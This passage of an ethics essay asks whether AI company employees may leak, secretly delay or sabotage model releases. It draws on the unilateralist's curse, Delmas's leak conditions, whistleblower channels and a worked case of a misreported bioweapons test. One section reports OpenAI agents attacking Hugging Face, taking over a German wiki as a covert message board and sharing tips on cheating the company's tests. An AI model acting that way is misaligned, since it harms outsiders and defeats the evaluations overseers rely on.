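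In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), researchers outside the companies, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that even electricity and the internet count as "normal" technologies in their sense. The three researchers criticise many AI executives for ignoring these limits on the speed of change, and some of the industry's fiercest critics for relying mainly on slowing AI down. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

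They also doubt many forecasts about AI improving itself. Most tests measure tasks whose success is easy to verify, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

The engineer may know more than these researchers about an unreleased model. But he learns little from his access about how quickly hospitals, armies or criminals will change what they do, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Inside knowledge also doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Amodei presumably knows as much about unreleased models as almost any employee, and he wants to slow their development, not stop it. The engineer need not simply defer to him, since Amodei has a commercial interest in continuing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s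 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

An employee who secretly delays a model has to be right about the danger and also about whether a delay would help at that moment. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how more powerful ones might go wrong. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, an engineer who secretly delayed a model in 2023 would have gained time that nobody could have used well.

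Employees may have reason to act while experts still disagree about the danger, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify expensive precautions. By the time everyone agrees, it may be too late to take them. But experts also disagree about which precautions would help, so an employee who secretly chooses one for everybody needs a good reason to trust her choice.

### The unilateralist's curse

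Even careful people with good motives can produce bad results when each can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that several people can each release a piece of information, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each person estimates the value of releasing it, and the information comes out if even one of them overestimates that value badly enough. The more people there are, the more likely it is that someone will make this mistake.

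In their model, an act has a true value V*, and each person's estimate equals V* plus a random error. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero. If V* is negative and p is the chance that one person mistakenly acts, the chance that at least one of N people does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

This formula assumes that people's errors are independent. If 20 employees each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If action required at least three of the 20 to reach the same mistaken conclusion independently, the chance of a mistaken action would be only about 7.5 per cent.

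Some kinds of covert resistance are open to many more people than others. Only four people have seen the evaluator's original result. If each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly leaking it, the chance of a mistaken leak would be about 19 per cent. Far more people can usually slow a project down. If 200 engineers could each hold up a release, and each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance of at least one mistaken delay would be about 87 per cent.

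Bostrom and colleagues treat obstruction as the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic person decides for everyone when any one person can block a project. One of their examples is the veto that each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council holds. However, a country casts its veto openly and usually has to defend it, while a secret saboteur's colleagues may not know that anyone has blocked their work.

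The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an example of an insider whose forecast led him to act alone. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set Britain's atomic bomb project in motion. Although he was an expert with good motives, he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, on which his decision had depended. He then left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his original decision was wrong.

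### How secrecy prevents correction

The obvious remedy is to share evidence before anyone acts. In the evaluator's case, a colleague might have seen later tests that she hasn't and could explain why the report differs from her result. If she tells nobody, she cannot learn this. She also cannot learn how many colleagues considered a leak and decided against it, because others cannot see a decision not to leak.

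Secrecy can also cause people to duplicate one another's work. If 20 employees each independently have a 5 per cent chance of acting, the chance that two or more of them act is about 26 per cent. A second copy of a leaked document does little extra harm, but three engineers who each secretly add two weeks to a schedule may cause a six-week delay that none of them wanted.

A person who cannot consult anyone can still allow for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that she ask how valuable the act would be if her estimate were the highest in the group, as it probably is if nobody else has acted. In their example, the true value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and estimates are typically off by 1. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. These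 figures depend on the example's assumptions, and an employee can seldom put a number on the value of a leak. But the general advice is sound, and she should require stronger evidence when more people could have acted and did not.

She could also imagine a vote and act only if she thinks a majority would approve, but it matters a great deal who votes. A vote among staff may be skewed, because people who thought the work too dangerous may have resigned or never applied. A vote among the public would include those who bear the risk, but they have not seen the evidence. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suggest imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. This exercise is useful for the evaluator, although the voters she imagines would have seen her result and perhaps not the later tests.

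### When everyone makes the same mistake

Colleagues seldom judge independently, because they read the same internal reports and many follow the same forecasters. Suppose that all 20 employees rely on a single safety test, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that the test misleads them all. The chance that somebody wrongly acts is then 5 per cent, instead of the 64 per cent it would be if each employee had an independent 5 per cent chance of error. But the chance that three or more make the same mistake is also 5 per cent, so requiring three people to agree gives no protection.

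Shared errors therefore make the curse milder but make agreement weaker evidence. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a population in which 90 per cent take their opinion from the same guru. The other 10 per cent follow many different gurus and all think the majority's guru is wrong. The minority's agreement may be better evidence, because its members reached it from different sources.

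An employee who worries about AI may find that several colleagues agree with her. Their agreement is stronger evidence if one of them ran a separate experiment than if they all read the same essay. But agreeing about the danger does not imply support for secret obstruction. The employees who signed the June 2024 open letter agreed that the technology was dangerous and that staff should be free to say so. Colleagues who agree can also often object together openly, which weakens the case for secrecy.

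### When silence is the mistake

The calculation so far has assumed that the act is harmful. If a leak would do good, the danger is that nobody will carry it out. Suppose that each of 20 employees independently has a 30 per cent chance of recognising that a document should be released. If any one of them can release it, it will almost certainly come out. Requiring three to agree lowers the chance only slightly, to about 96 per cent. But if each employee has only a 5 per cent chance of recognising that it should be released, requiring three to agree cuts the chance of disclosure from 64 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Waiting for agreement therefore works badly when most insiders cannot see the problem or do not want to see it.

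Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an awkward case for their view. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against leaking them. They suggest that a vote including outsiders might have come out differently. They also admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries, although such successes may be more memorable than the failures.

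*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face enough pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits and lost promotions, and that a further rule against acting alone would mostly silence people who ought to speak. Another commenter points out that the curse assumes everyone is judging the common good. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were involved in the policies the papers exposed, so their silence was poor evidence that silence was best. AI company employees who own shares also have a reason to want a release to go ahead, so the evaluator should give their silence less weight.

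This reply is convincing for employees who would have to speak under their own names, but less so for those who act in secret, because secrecy removes much of the pressure that is supposed to hold them back. Someone who expects never to be caught need not fear a lawsuit or a lost promotion. Harsher penalties for speaking openly give employees a better excuse for anonymity, but an anonymous employee also has less reason to check whether she is right.

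The 2013 paper raises a different worry, that a habit of conformity can strengthen groups that already have too much power. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. Society is better off if each boss withdraws whenever he likes. Similarly, a company that hides dangers from the public benefits if every employee waits for her colleagues' approval before speaking. This is a good reason not to let the company's staff be the only people who decide whether a warning should come out, but it does not help an employee work out whether her company is hiding a danger.

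### Companies that act alone

Employees may reply that their employers are the real unilateralists. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives them some support. He thinks the curse matters little where institutions catch mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. The curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. He concludes that large technology companies should not rely on their own first judgement of a product's safety, because they can release it to a vast number of people at once.

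So an AI company that trusts only itself makes much the same mistake as a secret saboteur. If several companies can each build a dangerous system, the one most confident that it is safe will probably build it first. But sabotage is a poor remedy, because it is likely to slow the wrong company. Amodei reports that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If people who worry about safety tend to choose more careful employers, their secret sabotage will mostly delay those employers, while the least careful company continues its work.

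Companies can also act alone without acting in secret. At the end of November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He described the company's safety measures as "voluntary and unilateral". Because he announced them, rivals could decide whether to follow and critics could point out flaws. Mowshowitz published a long response two days later. An engineer who secretly caused the same delay would have left everyone, including his managers, to plan around a false explanation.

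### Confidence and arrogance

Some philosophers think it arrogant to break the law on one's own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tine Hindkjær Madsen's paper *Are Dissenters Epistemically Arrogant?* (2021) as a response to this charge. In the summary of her doctoral thesis, *On Civil Disobedience and Liberal Democracy*, Madsen accepts that there is arguably a duty to respect fellow citizens' decisions even when they are unjust, but also holds that disobedience can relieve great injustices and failures of democracy. If it can, the mere fact that someone disobeys does not show that she is arrogant.

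*Against Epistemic Arrogance* (Blog of the APA, 2019) distinguishes arrogance from confidence. Its examples of arrogance are people of various political views who dismiss their opponents as uneducated or indoctrinated. A person can be very confident and still take contrary evidence seriously. On this account, the evaluator can trust a test she ran herself without being arrogant, but she would be arrogant if she assumed that every colleague who disagreed was greedy or cowardly, and so never asked what they knew.

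The philosopher Michael Patrick Lynch argues that a dissenter's community can be arrogant too, and that this can keep its members from being receptive to her, so that even well-argued dissent does no good. A manager who tells the evaluator that the matter is settled, and won't say why, may be arrogant in this way. His refusal gives her a reason to take her evidence to someone else, but it doesn't strengthen that evidence.

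An employee may act in secret because she is frightened rather than arrogant. If she leaks her results with a note on what she does not know, she invites others to correct her.

### Who else could claim the same permission

If sincere fear of a catastrophe entitles an employee to act in secret, other sincere beliefs would seem to as well. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A patriotic engineer might conclude that his company's caution is letting them get ahead, and hide a bad test result so that a release can go ahead. Amodei also thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An employee with a dying parent might hide the same result because she believes that delay kills people. A third employee, who fears that a few companies will control AI, might publish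 a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that other people can run it.

Liberals who defend a right to civil disobedience extend it to causes they oppose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in liberal democracies have recently disobeyed anti-discrimination laws and public health measures. Liberals can tolerate such acts more easily when they are open and restrained, because the public can respond to them, but a right to act in secret would protect people to whom nobody could respond.

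Delmas avoids this result by denying that anyone has a general right to uncivil disobedience. She requires that the cause be just, so on her view a sincere nationalist with an unjust cause acts wrongly. This is a good answer to the objection that her theory approves of every sincere lawbreaker. People with unjust causes may still claim her justification, but aggressors also claim self-defence, and that does not make the right of self-defence any less real.

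Her requirement is much less useful to the people who have to decide, since each believes his or her cause is just. Delmas's verdict on the Capitol rioters helps a little. It rules out an employee who ignores readily available evidence, but it does not clearly rule out the one who would publish the weights. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want defences that go beyond preventing the models' spread. They do not recommend leaking weights, but an employee who had read them carefully might conclude that guarding weights does little good, and no readily available fact would prove him wrong.

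All these employees may also have just causes, since protecting a country from tyranny, curing the sick, preventing a monopoly and preventing a catastrophe are all worthy aims. The employees disagree about whether a particular secret act would serve those aims and what harm it would do. Delmas's requirements that an act be necessary and proportionate are therefore more relevant than her requirement of a just cause. But judging whether acts like these are necessary and proportionate requires the same disputed forecasts.

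A permission that depends on the type of act is safer than one that depends on the cause. Suppose any employee may disclose documents showing that a company has lied to the public about a danger, provided she leaves out details that would help someone cause harm. Safety advocates and nationalists could both use this permission, and either way the public would learn something true. If employees were instead permitted to change a company's course secretly, a safety advocate could delay a release while a nationalist worked to speed it up, neither knowing about the other, and their colleagues could no longer trust the test results on which everyone's safety depends.

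## Anonymous leaks from AI companies

People inside AI companies already tell reporters what their employers are hiding, many of them anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* collects sixteen such anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI's companion article, *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up*, describes six people who spoke under their own names. Delmas wrote her three conditions for leaks of state secrets, so applying them to these cases is an inference.

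### The twenty-two cases

Of the six named people, Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents showing what Facebook knew about the harm its products caused. Most of the others objected, resigned or complained to regulators. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain Dragonfly, its secret project to build a censored search engine for China, and then resigned. Shane Jones reported his concerns about Microsoft's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. AIWI found that the named people had tried internal channels before going outside their companies. Three of the six later founded organisations, but Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, is still out of work despite winning two court cases and about £10,000.

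Of the sixteen anonymous cases, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. Five of them show the range:

| Published | What the sources disclosed | Who they were | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *Financial Times* | OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days | Eight people familiar with the testing | METR, an outside tester, corroborated the story |
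| August 2025, Reuters | A 200-page Meta policy allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children | A Meta employee | Meta revised the policy, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies |
| September 2025, *Business Insider* | Users had asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material, and it sometimes complied | More than 30 current and former xAI workers | Criminal investigations in France and Malaysia |
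| 2 February 2026, *Washington Post* | Safety staff at X and xAI had repeatedly warned managers that people could use the companies' AI tools to make such material | More than half a dozen former employees, who also disclosed documents | French police raided xAI's offices |
| February 2026, *The Information* | OpenAI had built a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks | One person familiar with the matter | Legal scholars raised questions under California labour law |

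AIWI published twenty-two of the more than seventy cases it reviewed, so the collection is not a representative sample and cannot show how often leaks are accurate or useful. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. Some of the anonymous sources were not AI company staff. They included Pentagon officials, who described a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

The newspapers protected their sources by withholding names and describing people only by their number and rough connection to the company. This protects thirty annotation workers better than one engineer, because a company can search its own records for employees who saw the leaked information. According to the leak-tracing story, OpenAI's security team did this by giving its custom ChatGPT news articles and access to internal messages, emails and documents. A reporter cannot prevent such a search by keeping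 a promise of confidentiality. Former employees are somewhat safer because the company can no longer dismiss them, but it can still sue.

### What the leaks caused

The Meta case is the best evidence that a leak had an effect. After Reuters published the policy, Meta confirmed that the document was real and then revised it. The attorneys general wrote about the same subject soon afterwards. Meta might have changed the policy eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the leak.

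The effect of the leaks about xAI is much less clear. French police raided the company's offices within days of the *Washington Post*'s February story, but AIWI says that criminal investigations "expanded" then, which implies that some had already begun. AIWI also credits the September 2025 disclosures with prompting a French investigation, so the raid may have had little to do with the February story. AIWI says that the former employees' disclosures gave regulators key evidence, which would be a better reason to credit them if the regulators confirmed it.

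Other claims of influence are weaker still. AIWI lists Meta's hiring of a new chief AI officer and about 600 redundancies among the results of leaks about its troubled Llama 4 model, but a company with a failing model has reason to reorganise even without leaks. AIWI's article also says that Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement influenced California's SB 53, but later concedes that the direct link is unknown.

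These doubts affect the moral argument because Delmas allows a leak that falls short on one condition if it does enough good, as she thinks Manning's did. If people credit leaks with everything that happened next, they will excuse careless leaks too readily, and future leakers will expect too much from their own.

### Wrongdoing, danger and trade secrets

A secret meets Delmas's subject condition if it hides serious wrongdoing or something the public ought to know and debate. Material from AI companies meets this condition to very different degrees.

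Leaks that expose **hidden wrongdoing** are the easiest to justify. If Grok produced sexual images of children and xAI reported nothing to the American clearing house for such material in 2024, as its workers' accounts suggest, the company had no legitimate interest in keeping that quiet. The same is true of a policy that let chatbots flirt with children, even if the policy was legal, and neither judgement depends on a forecast about AI.

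**Hidden risk** can meet the condition even when nobody has done wrong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, where they shared tips about cheating on the company's tests (Fortune, 2026).

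An employee who had leaked news of the wiki incident would have easily met the subject condition, because the agents had already harmed an outsider and other website owners could have used the warning. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The public therefore has a strong claim to the facts of an incident, but a weaker claim to an employee's private estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which she can publish as an opinion without leaking anything.

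Ordinary trade secrets, including training methods, unreleased products and model weights, fail the condition. Several of AIWI's cases contain much business news, such as the departure of half of xAI's founders. Investors may want to know such things, but that does not mean the public needs to.

One leak can contain more than one kind of material. The sources who said that Meta's largest Llama 4 model was not ready disclosed a commercial problem. They also alleged that Meta had submitted a specially optimised version of a model to public benchmarks, which could mislead customers and researchers about what they were getting. Delmas's condition would support disclosing the benchmark allegation but not the commercial problem, so a conscientious source would have to separate them.

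### What staff can try first

The act condition requires a leaker to try lawful ways of informing the public, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. AI company staff have more lawful ways to disclose information in December 2026 than they had two years earlier, but most involve telling officials rather than the public.

California's SB 53, in the text published by FindLaw, protects safety staff who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Someone who uses a large developer's anonymous internal channel must receive monthly updates, and the directors must normally see the reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

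LawAI identifies several weaknesses in the act. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. An employee who uses the internal channel in good faith but without reasonable cause for her belief has no claim under the act if the company identifies and punishes her.

**The European Union.** The EU's AI Office runs an online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. AIWI notes that this includes contractors and suppliers. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office acknowledges a report within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle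 the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office also began enforcing the act.

Congress has still not passed a whistleblower law for AI staff. Sayidali and colleagues favour Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if the danger were legal. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that include contractors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader bills before Congress in early December, none of which is law, that would all let the government block dangerous models.

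**Outside evaluators.** Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. An evaluator inside the company could check a worried employee's evidence against files the employee has not seen, which a newspaper or regulator cannot easily do.

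Talking to outsiders can still be risky. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The company called it a "breach of trust" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The researchers deny that their dealings with anyone went beyond the mandates of their jobs, and told Huo that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

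One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he learned that OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch, who works for AIWI, treats the episode as proof that companies cannot police themselves. The facts are disputed and do not establish this, nor do they show that telling an evaluator is useless. They do give other employees a reason to ask exactly what they may tell an evaluator before they say it.

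Six of the thirteen signatories of the June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* signed anonymously. The signatories' position is close to Delmas's. They accepted that once there was an adequate way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to warn the public, while avoiding unnecessary disclosure of confidential information. By this standard, the new channels in California and Europe strengthen the duty to report before leaking.

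More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a later letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. His resignation post received 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards and that company leaders' calls for a slowdown increased it further.

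So an employee who wants to say that AI is too dangerous doesn't need to leak. Coxon reached more people under his own name than most anonymous sources do. But a letter or a resignation is poor proof that a particular incident happened, and even Congress can struggle to obtain such evidence. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, complained to Sam Altman in September that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested about its models' cybersecurity incidents. Delmas's waiver, which applies when other routes would be useless, is most plausible in a case like this, where an insider holds specific evidence and the company has already refused to give it to people with a good claim to see it.

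### Whether the recipient can vet the material

Delmas wants a leaker to limit harm by editing the material and choosing its recipient carefully. Reporters could check the Meta policy by asking Meta about it, and readers could understand it without training. The xAI workers could describe what they had seen without passing on any images.

Results from dangerous-capability tests are harder for an editor to handle. She may not know whether a score on a biology test is alarming, or which lines of a transcript would help someone make a weapon. She can ask a specialist, but then one more person has the transcript. The leaker can avoid spreading the transcript by sending only the score, the company's own limit and the wording of its report, but then the editor has little basis for judging whether the test was sound.

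A technically skilled evaluator with access to the company is a better recipient for such material than a newspaper. A public authority may also be better, since it can keep a transcript confidential while experts read it. But LawAI warns that California's Attorney General will need outside expertise to assess catastrophic AI risks, so a public authority may be no more competent than a good science reporter. Publishing a model's weights almost necessarily fails the harm condition, because nobody can edit the weights to remove the danger or recall the copies.

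### What a liberal would still object to

A liberal could agree that the public needed to know about Grok and still object to how it found out. If an anonymous allegation is false, the people it accuses may suffer while the source loses nothing. In December 2025, for example, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded that research. *WIRED*'s story relied partly on four unnamed people, whom readers could not question, and partly on a parting message from a researcher, Tom Cunningham. Because Cunningham was named, readers could at least consider what he had been in a position to see.

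Readers can also account for a source's interests if they know who the source is. According to Tech Brew, a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026 used memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a rival company. Readers who know this can give his criticisms less weight where they favour Anthropic, which they could not do if the notes were anonymous.

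With SB 53, liberals also have a democratic argument against leaking to the press that they lacked in 2024. California's legislature chose to protect employees who disclose to officials and managers from retaliation, but not those who disclose to the press. An employee who goes straight to a newspaper therefore bypasses a procedure that elected representatives designed for her situation. This argument is fairly strong against skipping the procedure, but weak against leaking after it has failed. Declining to protect a disclosure is also not the same as forbidding it. Trade-secret law may forbid it, but that law was not written to decide what the public should know about dangerous AI.

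Lawful anonymous reporting avoids most of the liberal objections. Rawls demands openness from people who break the law, and someone who reports through a lawful channel is not breaking it. The legislature invited her to withhold her name. She leaves the decision about what happens next to officials, who can investigate and conclude that she was wrong. They can also question her through the EU's inbox. The company may never learn who accused it, but this matters less when investigators can examine its records instead of relying on her word.

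A lawful report may achieve nothing, though. The Attorney General could decide that the danger is real but legal, and the public would never hear of it. Liberals would then generally want the employee to speak under her own name, as Haugen did. Sagar would let her remain anonymous if the wrongdoing was gross. Applied to companies, that exception would plausibly cover workers who exposed child sexual abuse material, but it would not cover someone who thought her company's testing schedule was too short.

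### The evaluator's leak

The evaluator has nine days until the release, and the draft report still puts her biological-weapons result below the company's limit.

The employee's evidence concerns the kind of subject that, on Delmas's account, can justify a leak. If the report is false, the company is about to deceive the public about a danger that could kill people. But if later tests corrected her result, there is no wrongdoing to expose, and a leak would spread a false alarm. She should therefore ask her manager whether such tests exist and ask to see them. A refusal would not prove that the company was lying, but it would make an outside check more urgent.

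She has not yet met the act condition. The company has not published the draft, so she may not yet have a violation of SB 53 to report. For now, she has a better basis for reporting the danger itself. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, and her job probably places her among the staff who may report such a danger before anyone breaks the law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and her own test gives her much of that cause.

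The official response times are too long for her. The EU's AI Office may take seven working days to acknowledge a report and fourteen to decide whether it can handle one, and the company's internal channel only has to update her monthly. If her company has outside evaluators on site, and its agreement with them allows her to raise the matter, her best option is to tell them, since they could ask for the later tests the same afternoon. Otherwise she should contact the Attorney General at once and say when the release is due.

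Suppose she does all this and nobody responds by the eighth day. Whether Delmas's conditions then support a leak depends partly on how the company is releasing the model. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model later, so waiting a few more days is dangerous but not irreversible. If it is publishing the weights, nobody can undo the release, and the case for leaking beforehand is much stronger. In either case, she should disclose only her score, the company's limit and the draft's description of the result, to a reporter who can consult a biosecurity expert. She should also say that she has seen no later tests.

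If the company publishes the report with her result still misstated and nobody has shown her a reason, she can tell the Attorney General that she suspects a violation of SB 53. If that fails too, an anonymous leak would satisfy Delmas's conditions about as well as most real leaks do.

A liberal would recommend nearly the same order of steps but would be slower to accept the leak. Sagar asks for clear and convincing evidence of an abuse, which the employee does not have as long as later tests might explain the discrepancy. Walzer would want her name on the disclosure, but Greenawalt would accept her giving her name soon afterwards.

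Anonymity would not protect her for long anyway. Only four people saw the original result, and the company could narrow them down within days by searching its messages and files. Meanwhile, the other three would be under suspicion for something they did not do. Coming forward promptly would clear them and let the company, the public and the Attorney General ask her how she ran the test.

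## Deliberate slow work and sabotage at AI companies

If the evaluator reports or leaks her result and nobody acts, she might try to delay the release herself by working slowly or tampering with the company's systems. Neither method would alert anyone to the danger. Delmas, Lai and Brennan do not discuss such acts at AI companies, so applying their arguments here is again an inference.

### Slow work by people who cannot protest

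Poor farmers, slaves and conscripts have often resisted by quietly doing less than their rulers demanded. Scott, in *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989), lists foot-dragging, feigned ignorance and false compliance among the usual methods of relatively powerless groups. He calls them techniques of "first resort" where "open defiance is impossible or entails mortal danger". Slaves could not safely make the lawful appeals that Rawls wanted dissenters to try first.

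Scott studied Malaysian villages where the state had taken over the Islamic tithe, a tenth of each harvest that farmers had previously given voluntarily. Farmers hid some of their land, under-reported their crops or handed over spoiled rice. In one local sample they delivered less than a fifth of what the law required, without any riots or petitions. They thought the tithe was unfair, partly because none of the grain came back to the village's poor. Most kept giving rice privately to poor neighbours and relatives.

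Scott explains why people resist in this way, but he does not try to say when they are right to. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, an appraisal of his work, notes that principled motives matter little in his account. One of his arguments does bear on justification. He argues that observers who count only open protest as resistance may simply be measuring how repressive a society is. It would be unfair to think less of a slave for working slowly if his owner would have killed him for refusing to work.

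AI researchers are not much like these people. Scott observes that the middle and upper classes of a liberal democracy can influence the powerful through campaigns, lobbying and lawyers, whereas peasants often had no alternative short of rebellion. AI company staff have already signed public letters and resigned in protest. A researcher who speaks out may lose her job and a lot of money, but she does not risk her life.

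Some staff are more vulnerable to retaliation. SB 53 does not protect contractors, and an engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country if the company dismisses her. Fear of retaliation is a good reason for them to hide their names, but it doesn't justify keeping the danger secret, because they can report it anonymously.

The farmers were also protecting their own grain and labour from people who wanted to take them. An engineer who slows down a model is mostly trying to control what happens to other people, so she needs a reason to trust her judgement about what is good for them.

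Slow work also communicates less when only one person does it. Thousands of farmers hiding grain can show a government that its policy is failing, and Scott thinks such evasion helped force the agricultural reforms that China began in 1978. If one engineer delivers late, her managers will probably assume the problem was hard and assign someone to help her.

### Working to rule

Employees can also slow a company down by doing exactly what it tells them. When contract talks at American Airlines failed in 2012, pilots began reporting every minor fault for maintenance. The rules required this, but pilots had usually overlooked such faults so that flights could leave on time.

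In *Uncivil Obedience* (2015), the legal scholars Bulman-Pozen and Pozen treat work-to-rule as a mirror image of civil disobedience. Someone practising uncivil obedience acts from conviction, criticises a law or policy and hopes to change it, but breaks no law. They provoke people by following the rules more closely than anyone expects. The paper's opening example is a group of California motorists who protested against a 55 mph speed limit in 1993 by driving at 55.

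Evaluators at an AI company could do something similar. Suppose the company's published safety framework requires a second team to repeat any test whose result is close to a limit, and busy staff usually skip this. If the evaluators announced that they would no longer skip it, they would delay the model's release and their managers would know why. They would also be using the rule for its purpose, which is to catch mistakes about dangerous models.

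Hidden slow work is not uncivil obedience. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen count contracts among the rules a protester must obey, and an engineer who secretly works slowly is normally breaching her contract. She also communicates no protest. Employees who say they are only looking after safety may still be protesting if everyone understands what they are doing. But a few motorists who drove at the 55 mph speed limit without explanation would only annoy the people behind them, and an engineer who pretends to be careful doesn't even annoy anyone.

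Bulman-Pozen and Pozen have doubts about visible slow work too. Because it requires little sacrifice, a protester may turn to it before trying persuasion. When she denies what she is doing, she also makes it harder for others to hold her to account. Both worries are stronger for slow work that nobody recognises.

The legal position is uncertain. A Massachusetts court held in 1984 that teachers were striking unlawfully when they jointly refused customary tasks that their contract did not mention. But the National Labor Relations Board has protected employees who jointly declined work that was voluntary.

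Markovits (2016), in *Civility, Rule-Following, and the Authority of Law*, denies that work-to-rule is really obedience. He distinguishes the state, which governs people whether or not they consent, from an employer, whose authority rests on a contract. Citizens owe the state only what its laws clearly require, since a state that expected more would threaten their freedom. But no contract can cover everything, so employers and employees also owe each other good faith. Employees therefore breach the contract if they exploit gaps in the workplace rules to extract concessions without provocation. Markovits thinks the case is entirely different when employees are responding to an exploitative employer.

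On this view, staff owe their company a kind of cooperation they do not owe the state, even though nobody elected the company's managers. That is a reason against slow work, but it doesn't make it wrong for evaluators to insist on a safety test. They want no concession for themselves, and the company has told the public it will run the test. An engineer who secretly works slowly is much harder to defend, because she exploits the company's trust in her judgement about how long the work should take.

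### If the evaluator works slowly

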